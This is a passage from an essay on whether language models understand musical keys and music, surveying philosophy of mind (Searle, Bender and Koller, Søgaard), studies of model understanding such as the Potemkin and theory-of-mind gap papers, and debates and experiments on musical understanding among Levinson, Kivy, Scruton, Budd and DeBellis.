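None of the four accounts requires a self-description. Only Hills's includes explaining something in words, and that explanation is about keys, not the explainer's own mind.

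### Views that rule language models out

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses an English rulebook to match the characters by shape to a reply, then copies it out and passes it back. The replies look like a native speaker's. Searle argues that the person still doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer doesn't either, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. The rulebook could also contain a reply to the question "How do you organise the musical keys?", so on Searle's view even a perfect self-description wouldn't show understanding.

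The best-known objection is that the person is only one part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in their head, and still not understand. His answer is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepted the objection, because the memorised rules might amount to a separate system whose understanding the person doesn't share. Experiments on language models can't settle the matter, since Searle's argument covers every program, whatever structures it contains. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes Searle's conclusion that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality", the property of being about something. Søgaard points out that this conclusion needs the further premise that rules about symbols can never be enough to produce meaning, and that this premise may be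 false.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a narrower claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. Their argument would count against a model trained only on text, but not necessarily against one that also learned from sound.

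Søgaard answers by separating inferential meaning, which concerns how expressions relate to one another (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential meaning, which concerns how words relate to things. Models draw correct inferences about text they haven't seen, and most are too small to have memorised more than a fraction of their training data, so Søgaard finds it odd to deny them inferential meaning.

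The case for referential meaning rests on an experiment that produces a working bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Researchers train networks on two languages separately, then line up the networks' arrangements of words by shape alone. Søgaard infers that the arrangements reflect something outside either language.

That argument works less well for keys. Most words have an irregular pattern of neighbours, which determines how the two arrangements fit together. Twelve keys spaced evenly on a circle look the same after any of twelve rotations, with or without flipping the circle over. The circle therefore fits in 24 ways, and its shape can't show which point is C. A real model's circle would probably have some irregularities that help identify the keys, for instance because people write about C major more often than F♯ major.

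Bender and Koller may be right that a model trained only on text doesn't know what G major sounds like. But the circle of fifths consists of relations between keys, and inferential meaning might be enough to understand those relations.

### Four imagined models

The table shows whether each of four imagined models understands how the keys are related, according to each of these views. The model in the second column can repeat the textbook sentence about the circle but can't reason from it.

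| View | Uses the circle, can't describe it | Describes it, doesn't have it | Does both, with no connection | Does both, and the circle causes the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities (Hills) | Partly, since it can't explain | No | Yes | Yes |
| What depends on what (Woodward) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Connections (Kvanvig) | Yes, if using connections counts as grasping them | Hardly | Mostly | Yes |
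| Compression (Wilkenfeld) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese room (Searle) | No | No | No | No |
| Form without meaning (Bender and Koller) | No, if it learned only from text | No | No, if it learned only from text | No, if it learned only from text |

The last two columns are nearly identical. On these views, the cause of the description matters little to whether a model understands, but it matters a lot to whether the description is evidence of understanding, because someone who sees only the words can't tell the last three models apart.

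Premise 5 is true on the first four views, but only because it contains the word "uses". The model in the last column would keep almost all its understanding even if it could no longer describe the circle.

Using a structure can't be enough either. A student can find the neighbours of any key by turning a cardboard wheel with the twelve keys printed round its edge. The wheel has the right structure and its answers depend on that structure, but nobody thinks it understands music. Søgaard deals with such cases by requiring an internal model of the world to support inferences about a sizeable share of everyday concepts. By this standard, a water clock doesn't understand time. The "Yes" entries in the first column are therefore plausible only if the language model connects its circle of keys with many other things, such as chords, melodies and the ways pieces end.

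The second model would also have a stronger claim to understanding if it could reason in writing. It could write down that neighbours lie seven semitones apart and work out new cases from that, much as a student does with a printed circle. It would then have most of the abilities on Hills's list without having the circle in its activations, so premise 1 would be false of a model that arguably understands.

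### Understanding without a description

Fluent speakers can use a structure well without being able to describe it. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a wug, then a drawing of two of them, and asked the children to finish a sentence about the pair. Most said "wugs", with a z sound at the end. English plurals end in an s sound after some consonants, as in "cats", and in a z sound after others, as in "dogs". The children had never heard "wugs", so they must have been applying a pattern. Few adults can state that pattern, and even fewer five-year-olds can.

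These speakers seem to understand English but not English grammar, and "understanding keys" is ambiguous in the same way. A model that only uses the circle might understand music as a speaker understands English. To understand music *theory*, it would also have to explain why the keys are related. It need not explain its own activations, just as a linguist can explain plurals without knowing how their own brain produces them.

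Scientific understanding may also require an explanation that other scientists can follow. Queloz and Beckmann cite the view of Florian Boge and colleagues that what a scientist understands is often tacit, and becomes scientific understanding only once it is put into such an explanation.

Explanations also expose gaps in understanding. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people felt fairly sure they understood everyday devices such as zips, but rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how the devices work. Teachers ask for explanations partly for this reason. When a person explains something well, that is decent evidence that they can do other things with the same knowledge.

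### A correct definition and a failed rhyme

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same holds for language models. They argue that exams work, despite covering only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

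Put formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation $f$ that people actually have,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

So a person who gets the keystone right has understood the concept. A language model might interpret the concept in a way that no person does, so it could get the keystone right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

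The test used definitions as keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is how often they failed to use a concept correctly after defining it correctly.

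| Task | All models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Writing an example | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The researchers doubled the rates for judging examples so that a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. The models therefore got just over a quarter of the judging questions wrong, compared with 40% of the writing and editing tasks.

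In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem in this scheme, it ended the third line with "soft", although the first line ended in "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

Because a single definition may seem too little to count as a keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model had defined the concept and judged several examples correctly. Its later answers were only modestly more reliable in these cases. They also asked each model whether its own examples were genuine. On a scale where 1 is as inconsistent as guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still did badly on the three main tasks, so a model can judge its own examples consistently and still apply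 a concept wrongly.

In a more general test, models wrote new questions about concepts they had handled correctly, answered them, and then graded the answers. Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. The average rate in this test was 0.62, again doubled. The researchers call this a lower bound because a lenient grader would miss some errors. But it is a lower bound only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstanding, and some questions may have been ambiguous.

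*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human comparison group. This is a good objection. If some people recite definitions without understanding them, then a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people, and Mancoridis and colleagues can't infer that the models fail in ways that no human would. The post's author still expects people to fail less often than the models did.

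The rhyme example is also stranger than ordinary rote learning. A pupil who can explain the scheme, and can tell that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft", would normally notice the problem before handing in the poem. Regardless of how the models compare with people, a correct definition was weak evidence that these seven models could use the concept in practice.

Conversely, a model may not need to understand something to generate it. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a 2024 study that reached this conclusion after finding that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about text or images that AI had generated.

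### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The models in the Potemkin study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on newer ones. Several studies from 2026 test something similar.

The clearest gap comes from small models and questions about other people's beliefs. In an invented example, a shopper picks up a sealed packet of biscuits that has gone mouldy inside. One question asks whether the shopper knows about the mould, and another whether the shopper will pay for the packet or complain. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of questions about what a person believed or knew, but only 28.9% of questions about what the person would do. Each question had two possible answers, so the model did much worse on the second kind than it would have by guessing. Uncertainty alone can't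 explain that, so something must have pulled the model towards the wrong answer.

Reminding the model of the person's mental state raised the second figure to 63.2%. The model could nearly always work out that mental state when asked, so without the reminder it apparently wasn't using what it could have stated. But Saxena and colleagues caution that the improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Worked examples improved its predictions of behaviour by a similar amount, but made it worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable.

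*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests two small OpenAI models on a market game in which sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini stated the right strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the condition, but turned it into a correct move in only 1 of 135 judgements. In one of the five conditions, GPT-5-mini's moves were right as often as its statements, but only about 26% of the time.

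*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models arbitrary rules, such as the order in which to stack objects, and had them carry out tasks on a computer or with a simulated two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra, a current model, answered 98% of the questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the robot tasks. Much of this gap is probably due to the difficulty of controlling a robot, which a model can fail to do even if it understands the rule. On computer tasks with the rule in writing, the same model succeeded at 89% of those that were easy to carry out and 51% of those that were hard. The researchers graded difficulty independently of the rule.

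Even perfect execution leaves open how many correct answers it would take to show that a model has a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) address this question in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* through a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and always correctly, their answers fit addition. But they also fit "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The person's past answers don't show which rule they were following.

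This puzzle applies to the keys even though there are only twelve of them and a researcher can check them all, because the rule also covers questions that nobody has asked, such as which key lies 1,000 fifths above C. Dividing 1,000 by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is the key four fifths above C, which is E.

Kripke's puzzle applies to people too, so it gives no special reason to deny that models understand. Barman and colleagues report experiments that give a stronger reason. The models they trained added numbers of familiar lengths almost perfectly, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Various remedies changed the length at which this happened, but none prevented it, and an explicit description of the rule wasn't enough either. Someone who has learned to add might make more mistakes with longer numbers, but wouldn't suddenly lose the method.

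### Separate circuits for explaining and performing

Queloz and Beckmann suggest why inferring competence from a good explanation is fairly safe for people but unsafe for language models. People who can do a task can usually also explain it, predict results, spot mistakes and reason about what would happen if things were different. The principles they cite also usually guide what they do. Queloz and Beckmann call this *cross-capacity integration*. In a language model, many mechanisms contribute to the output in parallel, and the circuits that explain a task may be separate from those that perform it. One of their examples is Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59.

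*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that models explain procedures and execute them along "geometrically separated" pathways. It reports, for instance, that models could recite how to compare decimals and still fail to do it reliably. However, separation in the activations is weak evidence of separate pathways, because "Explain how to compare decimals" and "Which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11?" are different requests, and their activations should differ even if both answers draw on the same knowledge. A better test would be to damage the mechanism that compares decimals and check whether the explanations also get worse. The same test would work for a model that uses a circle of fifths to write music.

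Queloz and Beckmann also reject the word "Potemkin". They argue that there is something behind GPT-4o's façade, because the model could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that the line broke it. The model may have had a mechanism that could find the right rhyme but failed to affect what it wrote. That mechanism might have stayed inactive, worked from a wrong interpretation of the case, or been overridden by stronger mechanisms. Or the model might not have been able to do enough computation before it had to answer.

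Experiments on other tasks show that sound mechanisms can also be outweighed there. In one case that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, researchers found a circuit that correctly classifies arguments as logically valid or invalid. Mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the content can outweigh this circuit when a valid argument has an absurd premise, such as "all vegetations are institutions". In another case, models failed to balance brackets, and strengthening their more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Nobody has traced how GPT-4o produced the failed rhyme, so the example doesn't show whether the model lacked a suitable mechanism or had one that went unused. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, and their reading of the Potemkin study is only a possibility.

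Queloz and Beckmann's own definition is that a model understands what it is doing if the internal circuitry that produces its answer is sound for that task. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states match the relevant elements and relations of the domain and it uses this match to get the right answers. It must be present, the case at hand must activate it correctly, and it must control the output. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, meaning how reliably the circuitry governs what the model does. If a model had an excellent internal circle of fifths that rarely affected the music it wrote, its understanding would be deep but have little hold.

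By this definition, the imagined model that only uses the circle understands what it is doing when it writes music, even though it can't describe the circle. The model that uses and describes the circle, with no connection between the two abilities, may understand each task separately. We would need experiments to find out whether its understanding carries over from one task to the other.

The definition also changes how researchers should interpret experiments on the circle. If they disabled a model's circle of fifths and it still named related keys correctly, this wouldn't show that the model never relied on the circle, or that it doesn't understand keys without it, because models often have several circuits that can do the same job. When researchers searched GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, twenty times for a circuit that could do a given task, they found multiple circuits with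 little overlap. Finding a crude shortcut also doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Claude's rough estimate of 36 + 59 would be useless alone, but Claude combines it with the last digit to get the exact answer.

One objection is that the definition is too generous. It implies that a pocket calculator understands addition, because the calculator's addition circuitry is sound, activates correctly and controls the output. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding only for AI systems, and only for a stated task and range of cases, so they could accept a very narrow version of this conclusion. Anyone who finds that absurd could add Søgaard's requirement of breadth to the definition.

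### Whether "pattern-matching" is an alternative

A critic may reply that all of this is still pattern-matching. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that even GPT-5.1 is a token completion model, and that its "reasoning" is a feature built on the same mechanism. This correctly describes what the model does at each step. But Beckmann and Queloz point out that the task developers train a network on reveals little about how the network carries it out. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) goes further and argues, based on tests that resemble learning an invented language, that patterns among symbols can't by themselves explain how models follow unfamiliar rules.

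Queloz and Beckmann argue that someone who refuses to speak of understanding will end up reintroducing it. Their doctor, who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis, could try to avoid the word. The model's benchmark score isn't enough, because a model can score well by using shortcuts, and this patient is unusual. Its record on similar patients would be more useful, but which patients count as similar depends on what disease this patient has, which the doctor doesn't yet know. So the doctor has to ask how the model reached its answer. Would the answer change if the disease were different, and would it stay the same if the question were reworded? Would the method extend to new cases? Do the model's answers about causes, symptoms and treatment fit together? Has it found a rule that covers many cases?

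The doctor avoids the word "understanding", but these questions correspond to the four accounts of it: what depends on what, abilities, connections and compression.

Researchers can sometimes check what a model's answer depends on. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. The description activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder, and these led to the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested "decreased appetite", which fits another diagnosis it had represented. The model's suggestion therefore depended on a diagnosis, not only on which symptoms tend to appear together in medical text.

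The best deflationary answer is to keep the distinction and drop the word. Li and colleagues, in their work on world models, show how this could be done. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input, $f_1$ the part of the network that computes the activations, and $\varphi$ a function that gives a simplified description of the world. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$ can recover that description from them:

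$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

For musical keys, $w$ could be a piece of music, $\alpha$ the act of writing it down, and $\varphi(w)$ the position of its key on the circle of fifths. Li and colleagues count the world model as *learned* only if an equally simple function couldn't recover that position directly from the input, and as causal only if it affects the output. Without any reference to understanding, these two conditions distinguish a language model that uses an internal circle of fifths from one that only repeats a textbook description.

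Queloz and Beckmann would probably reply that this is the concept of understanding under another name. But people who use the word "understanding" ordinarily also expect that someone who can explain a thing can do it, and Queloz and Beckmann argue that this expectation fails for language models. Without it, "understanding" means roughly a reliable mechanism that controls the output. A deflationist can fairly object that using the word in this sense encourages people to keep the expectation, and so to trust a model because it explains things well.

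That is a good reason to avoid the word, but a deflationist who says "it's only pattern-matching" still has to say which patterns a model has found and whether they control what it does. For the model with the circle of fifths, both sides would run the same experiments on its activations, and neither would accept its self-description as a substitute.

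## Musical understanding: describing form and hearing it

A model that correctly explains how keys are related may understand music theory, but whether it understands music is a separate question, one that philosophers debated about people long before language models existed. An audience may read in a programme note that the beauty of a symphony lies in its large-scale plan of keys. Cook (1990), in *Music, Imagination, and Culture*, points out that most listeners can't hear such plans, and that reading such a note can make them feel they enjoy the music without understanding it. Either these listeners are missing something essential to understanding music, or the note describes something that understanding doesn't require.

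### Following music and knowing its form

Jerrold Levinson takes the listeners' side in *Music in the Moment* (1997). He argues that people understand a piece mainly by hearing each short passage and how it leads to the next, and that they don't need to grasp the whole. This view is called concatenationism because it treats music as a chain. Most of Levinson's list of what basic understanding involves, quoted in a review of the book (London 1999), concerns the listener's experience, such as absorption in the present moment and a sense of the emotion expressed. Two items are easier to test: the ability to reproduce a passage and the ability to continue it.

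Levinson accepts that large-scale form exists and that people can enjoy studying it, but argues that this pleasure is weaker and depends on enjoying the music from moment to moment. London sums up the main argument with an example: if someone has to tell you that a piece follows the golden section throughout, you evidently didn't hear it, and knowing it won't make the piece sound any better.

Tozawa, in *Music is a Chain or a Hierarchy of Events?*, describes Peter Kivy as Levinson's harshest critic. Kivy argues that knowledge of form gives a listener more to hear and so more to appreciate. A classical sonata movement, for instance, presents its themes in two keys and later brings them all back in the home key. A listener who knows this can anticipate the return and notice when the composer delays it. Kivy counts this awareness as part of understanding the music, whereas Levinson would call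 it an intellectual extra.

London raises a different objection, that anyone with even a basic understanding of a piece would surely recognise that it had ended or was about to end, and that Levinson's account hardly allows for this. This is partly a claim about what listeners notice, and Cook had already tested a similar one.

### Whether listeners notice the final key

Nearly all Western music from about 1700 to 1900 ends in the key in which it began. Theorists call this tonal closure and consider it very important. In *The Perception of Large-Scale Tonal Closure* (1987), Cook tested whether it affects listeners. Music students heard six piano excerpts, lasting from under 30 seconds to about six minutes, each in its original form and in a version with part of the music transposed so that it ended in a different key. The students compared the two versions for expressiveness, coherence, pleasure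 and sense of completion.

Only the shortest excerpt, the opening ten bars of Brahms's *Haydn Variations*, gave a clear result whichever version the students heard first. For a short Liszt piece that leaves F♯ major and returns to it, slightly more students preferred the original to a version ending in D♯ major, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For a Brahms intermezzo, slightly more preferred the altered version. The students also tended to prefer whichever version they heard second.

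Another of Cook's tests bears on London's objection. Cook had students listen to the first movement of an easy Beethoven sonata and stopped it just before the last two chords. They often predicted that it would go on for another minute or more. When they heard the two chords, they knew at once that it was over, so they recognised the ending from the chords themselves and not from the larger form.

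One weakness critics have found in the main experiment is that students who had no preference may still have noticed the change of key. Marvin and Brinkman therefore asked 36 musicians directly whether excerpts ended in the key in which they had started (*The Effect of Modulation and Formal Manipulation on Perception of Tonic Closure*, 1999). The musicians were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Theorists and musicologists scored 71%, performers 61% and composers 48%. In a second experiment, with rearranged pieces by Handel, the musicians scored 55%, which was roughly chance. Some may never have worked out the first key, and so would have had nothing to compare the final key with.

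Spyra and Woolhouse (2023), in *Influence of surface features on the perception of nonadjacent musical phrases*, object that Cook did not separate local effects from global ones. Transposing the end of a piece also changes the join where the transposition starts, and listeners may have reacted to that. Cook suspected that this had happened with the Brahms intermezzo.

Later experiments measured how long the first key lasts in memory. Farbood (2016), in *Memory of a Tonal Center After Modulation*, asked trained musicians to move a slider to show how much tension they heard as chords left a key and came back to it. The musicians still showed signs of remembering the first key after 15 to 20 seconds in another one, but there was too little evidence that the memory lasted longer. Spyra (2022) found effects lasting up to 33 seconds with music more decorated than Farbood's plain chords. The exact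 limit is still in dispute, but all these times are far shorter than a sonata movement.

Tillmann and Bigand (2004), in *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception*, think such findings fit Levinson's view. In their own most drastic test, they cut three pieces into chunks of about six seconds and played the chunks in reverse order. Listeners without musical training rated the reordered versions as expressive and coherent as the originals, though rating scales may be too coarse to detect what the listeners lost. In a similar study of a Mozart symphony, the average ratings were higher for the original, but not by enough to rule out chance.

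People can also hear more form than they usually do. Cook describes a 1973 study by Alan Smith in which advanced music students heard part of a Haydn movement and were then asked which point in the form it had reached. They did no better than chance at first, but did well once they knew the question was coming. Kivy can point out that the students were able to follow the form, though Levinson can reply that they weren't doing so until they expected to be asked.

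A language model given the score could compare the first and last chords and identify all of Cook's altered endings. It would then do better than professional musicians at noticing tonal closure, but this wouldn't show that it had the musical understanding ordinary listeners have, since most of them enjoy the music without noticing tonal closure.

### Hearing sounds as music

Roger Scruton thinks that understanding music lies in how a person hears it. In *The Aesthetics of Music* (1997), he argues that sounds and music are the same events, but that we hear them differently when we hear them as music. The cowbells in Mahler's Sixth Symphony, for example, stop sounding like cowbells and become part of the music. We also hear melodies rise, fall and move towards a close, although nothing moves through space. Scruton thinks nobody can hear music as music without this metaphor of movement in space.

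Malcolm Budd agrees that musical understanding lies in the hearing, but denies that it requires metaphor. According to a review of his *Aesthetic Essays*, he replies that we can hear an instrument's tone colour without thinking of anything outside sound, even though we often describe it with metaphors such as "bright". Budd also argues in "Understanding Music" (1985) that a listener can hear a cadence without thinking of it in an analyst's terms.

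Tillmann and Bigand describe an experiment that helps explain "hearing as". The experimenters wrote pairs of melodies with the same rhythm, the same rises and falls in pitch, and almost the same notes. The main difference was in the first five notes, which put one melody in A minor and the other in G major. Both musicians and non-musicians judged that more than 40% of the notes had changed. The note A sounds settled in A minor but unresolved in G major, and people apparently heard that difference as a different note.

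Non-musicians who heard this presumably couldn't have explained it. In *Music and Conceptualization* (1995), Mark DeBellis argues that untrained listeners can hear a note or chord in its musical role without having the concept of that role. In his view, training in theory then changes the hearing itself, because the concepts become part of how the listener hears the sound. A trained listener hears the chord *as* a dominant, the chord that usually leads back to the home chord, rather than working this out afterwards.

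On DeBellis's account, a correct description can be part of hearing, but it can also exist without any hearing. On the circle of fifths, for example, C major and G major are one step apart in either direction. But according to *Tonal modulation influences on musical sight-reading*, several studies found that listeners hear the move from G to C as larger than the move from C to G. No arrangement of points on a circle can reproduce this, because the distance between two points is the same both ways. A model could describe the circle perfectly and still be wrong about how large a change of key sounds.

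Finding the circle in a model's activations would probably not persuade Scruton either. In *Music and Cognitive Science*, he complains that talk of "representations" moves attention from the thing heard to the process of hearing it.

### Reading about music, reading scores and learning from sound

These positions were all about people. The table applies them to three kinds of model, and its entries are inferences from each view.

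| Position | Has only read about music | Reads scores | Trained on sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinson: following from moment to moment | No | Partly, if following written notes counts | The best candidate |
| Kivy: knowing the form adds to understanding | Has the knowledge, but no listening for it to improve | Can track the form, perhaps better than listeners do | May follow the music without this knowledge |
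| Scruton and Budd: hearing in the right way | No | No | Only if it hears at all |
| DeBellis: hearing with or without theory's concepts | Concepts without hearing | Concepts without hearing, or neither | Perhaps like an untrained listener |

The middle column is the hardest to judge. Dickson (2024) argues in *Musical Notation* that a score is mainly a set of instructions for performers and only secondarily represents a structure of sounds. On that view, a model that reads scores well may grasp what a performance would require without grasping what it would sound like. But listening isn't always the better way to understand a piece. Cook gives the example of Webern's Symphony, in which whole sections run forwards and then backwards. Music students who listened to it did not notice this, though anyone with the score can check it.

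*Structure Only* (2026) is an online collection of essays about music, mostly credited to Claude. Its statement of purpose, *What remains when you remove the sound*, compares music to a language with a grammar: "I can read that grammar. I just can't hear it being spoken." The essays describe how pieces are built, based on their scores or guitar tablature. A human editor who can hear the music checks each essay, and the site promises to publish corrections from people who know the piece.

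This clearly illustrates the claim that a model can grasp musical structure without hearing, but it isn't evidence for it. The front page describes a rhythmic cycle by the metal band Meshuggah as 21/16 + 27/16 + 12/8 + 15/8, which it correctly totals as 102 sixteenth notes. It also says that you can't tap your foot to it. A reader could infer that from the notation or repeat it from the many things written about the band. A fairer test would use new scores that nobody has discussed and compare the essays with the judgements of musicians who hadn't read them.

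One of the essays discusses William Basinski's *dlp 1.1*, which shows the limits of the method. In the piece, a short fragment repeats while the tape that carries it disintegrates. A diagram of the form is the letter A repeated, which leaves out everything that changes, because all the change is in the sound.

For models trained on sound, researchers can at least measure something like Levinson's moment-to-moment following. At each instant, such a model gives probabilities to what might come next, and its surprise at what does come is

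$$\text{surprise}(x_t) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the next fraction of a second of sound and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio* (2025) reports that one model's surprise falls when a passage repeats, and that it helps predict the electrical activity in people's brains as they listen to songs. Bjare, Bouquillard and colleagues (2026), in *MEX*, turned these checks into a standard set of tests. Their brain test asks whether surprise improves the prediction beyond what the changing loudness of the music already provides, which removes one dull explanation.

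A model's expectations can partly match those of listeners, which is good evidence that it follows music in the way Levinson requires. This evidence would not satisfy Scruton, since a system can predict how people respond to an experience without having it.

Assistants that accept sound files are a separate case because they are trained on some sound as well as a large amount of text. They are often much worse at listening than at reasoning. On Bradshaw and colleagues' piano questions, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 38.0 percentage points when given the notes as text but only 6.8 when given the recording. *PitchBench* (2026) found that such models identify pitch very unreliably and that programs built for the task do far better.

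### Four chords

The chords C major, A minor, D minor and G major together contain all seven notes of the C major scale, and no other major key has all seven.

In a correct analysis, the chords are I, vi, ii and V, numbered by their place in the scale. After the second chord, each chord's main note is a fifth below the one before (A, D, G), so the progression moves backwards round the circle of fifths. The progression sounds unfinished because it stops on the dominant, G major, one step before C.

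A listener who follows the progression doesn't need any of this terminology to expect C major next. Tillmann and Bigand describe experiments in which people heard seven chords and then had to decide quickly whether an eighth was in tune. Both musicians and non-musicians were faster when the eighth was the home chord than when it was another chord from the same key. Weiser (1990) found that people with no explicit knowledge of theory could rate how stable a two-chord cadence sounded.

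Three tasks can help distinguish the ability to analyze a piece of music from the ability to follow it, although what each shows depends on whether the model receives chord names, written notes or sound.

Given the four chord names, a text model can continue with "C major" by using the textbook rule that V leads to I. A model trained on notes has to infer the continuation from the notes. Aria, the model tested on Bach chorales, continued to the home chord less often when the dominant before it had a lowered note. If we treat its shares of home-chord continuations as probabilities, the lowered note raised the surprisal of the home chord from 0.19 to 0.96 bits. But as *From Individual Songs to Music Corpora* (2026) notes about music generators, a plausible result doesn't reveal why the model made that choice. Comparing Aria's probabilities for C major, F major and other chords with how quickly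 listeners respond to the same chords would be more informative.

Suppose a passage in C major ends on a G minor chord instead of G major. A listener can hear that something is off, while a text model can find the error by checking the chord's notes, since B♭ isn't in C major. Carone, Ripollés and Roman (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks*, tested the skill a model would need to catch the error from sound alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to sort 44 chords into four types, including major and minor. It was right at least 97.7% of the time from written notes but at most 52.3% from sound, where guessing would give 25%. That model is old now, but it could have explained correctly why the G minor chord was wrong and still missed it in a recording.

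A harder version would end on E minor. All the notes in that chord belong to C major, so checking for notes outside the key would find none. Someone following the progression should still notice that the pull towards the tonic has gone. This version is probably the better test of what Levinson means.

Transposed to D major, the progression becomes D major, B minor, E minor and A major. Working this out from the chord names only requires moving each chord up two semitones. People also transpose a tune whenever they sing it higher, though most of them couldn't name the notes.

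Recognising a transposition is easier than producing one, and a model can recognise one correctly while getting the notes wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether two recordings contained the same melody 80% to 95% of the time. But when Carone and colleagues also asked for the notes, it sometimes wrote down a melody that wasn't in the recordings. In one case the real melody began by going up and then down, but the model wrote one that went down and then up. For the second recording, it wrote the same wrong melody, correctly shifted by four semitones.

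To show the trained hearing that DeBellis describes, a model would have to name the chords' roles from sound alone, and its answers would have to depend on what it had heard. A model that recognised a common progression after two chords could name the remaining roles from memory. A tester could detect this by changing the last chord without warning.

### Disagreements about facts and about a word

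Levinson and Kivy disagree partly about the factual question of whether knowing a piece's form changes how it sounds to a listener. Researchers could teach the form to half of a group, then play everyone original and altered endings without telling them what to listen for. If the trained half responded differently to the endings, Kivy's case would be stronger. In Smith's study, which came close to this design, several hours of lessons enabled twelve- and thirteen-year-olds to keep track of the form of unfamiliar pieces. But they were following instructions to do so, and the tests did not measure whether they heard the music differently.

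Even if such an experiment settled what listeners hear, Levinson and Kivy could still disagree about whether to call knowledge of form part of understanding, though that would mostly be a disagreement about the word "understanding". Levinson speaks of "basic" understanding, which already allows for understanding beyond the basic kind. In *Conceptions of musical understanding*, 463 people completed the sentence "Musical understanding is" with answers about emotion, communication, analysis and knowledge about music, among other things.

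DeBellis's question is largely factual too. Experimenters can test whether people who don't know the word "dominant" still group dominant chords together, and they can run the same test on a model trained on sound. Budd and Scruton's dispute about metaphor is harder to test, since both would expect the same answers from a listener who calls a melody "rising".

Very little of this matters for a model that has only read about music. Levinson, Scruton and Budd would all deny that it understands music in their sense, and Kivy could grant that it knows a great deal about form. All four could agree that it knows music theory and has never heard any music.

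Levinson and Scruton would disagree more deeply about the model trained on sound. If its expectations matched those of listeners at every chord, Levinson's tests of continuing and reproducing music would count in its favour, but Scruton would still ask whether it heard music or only processed sound. Neither better predictions nor an agreed definition of understanding would answer that question.
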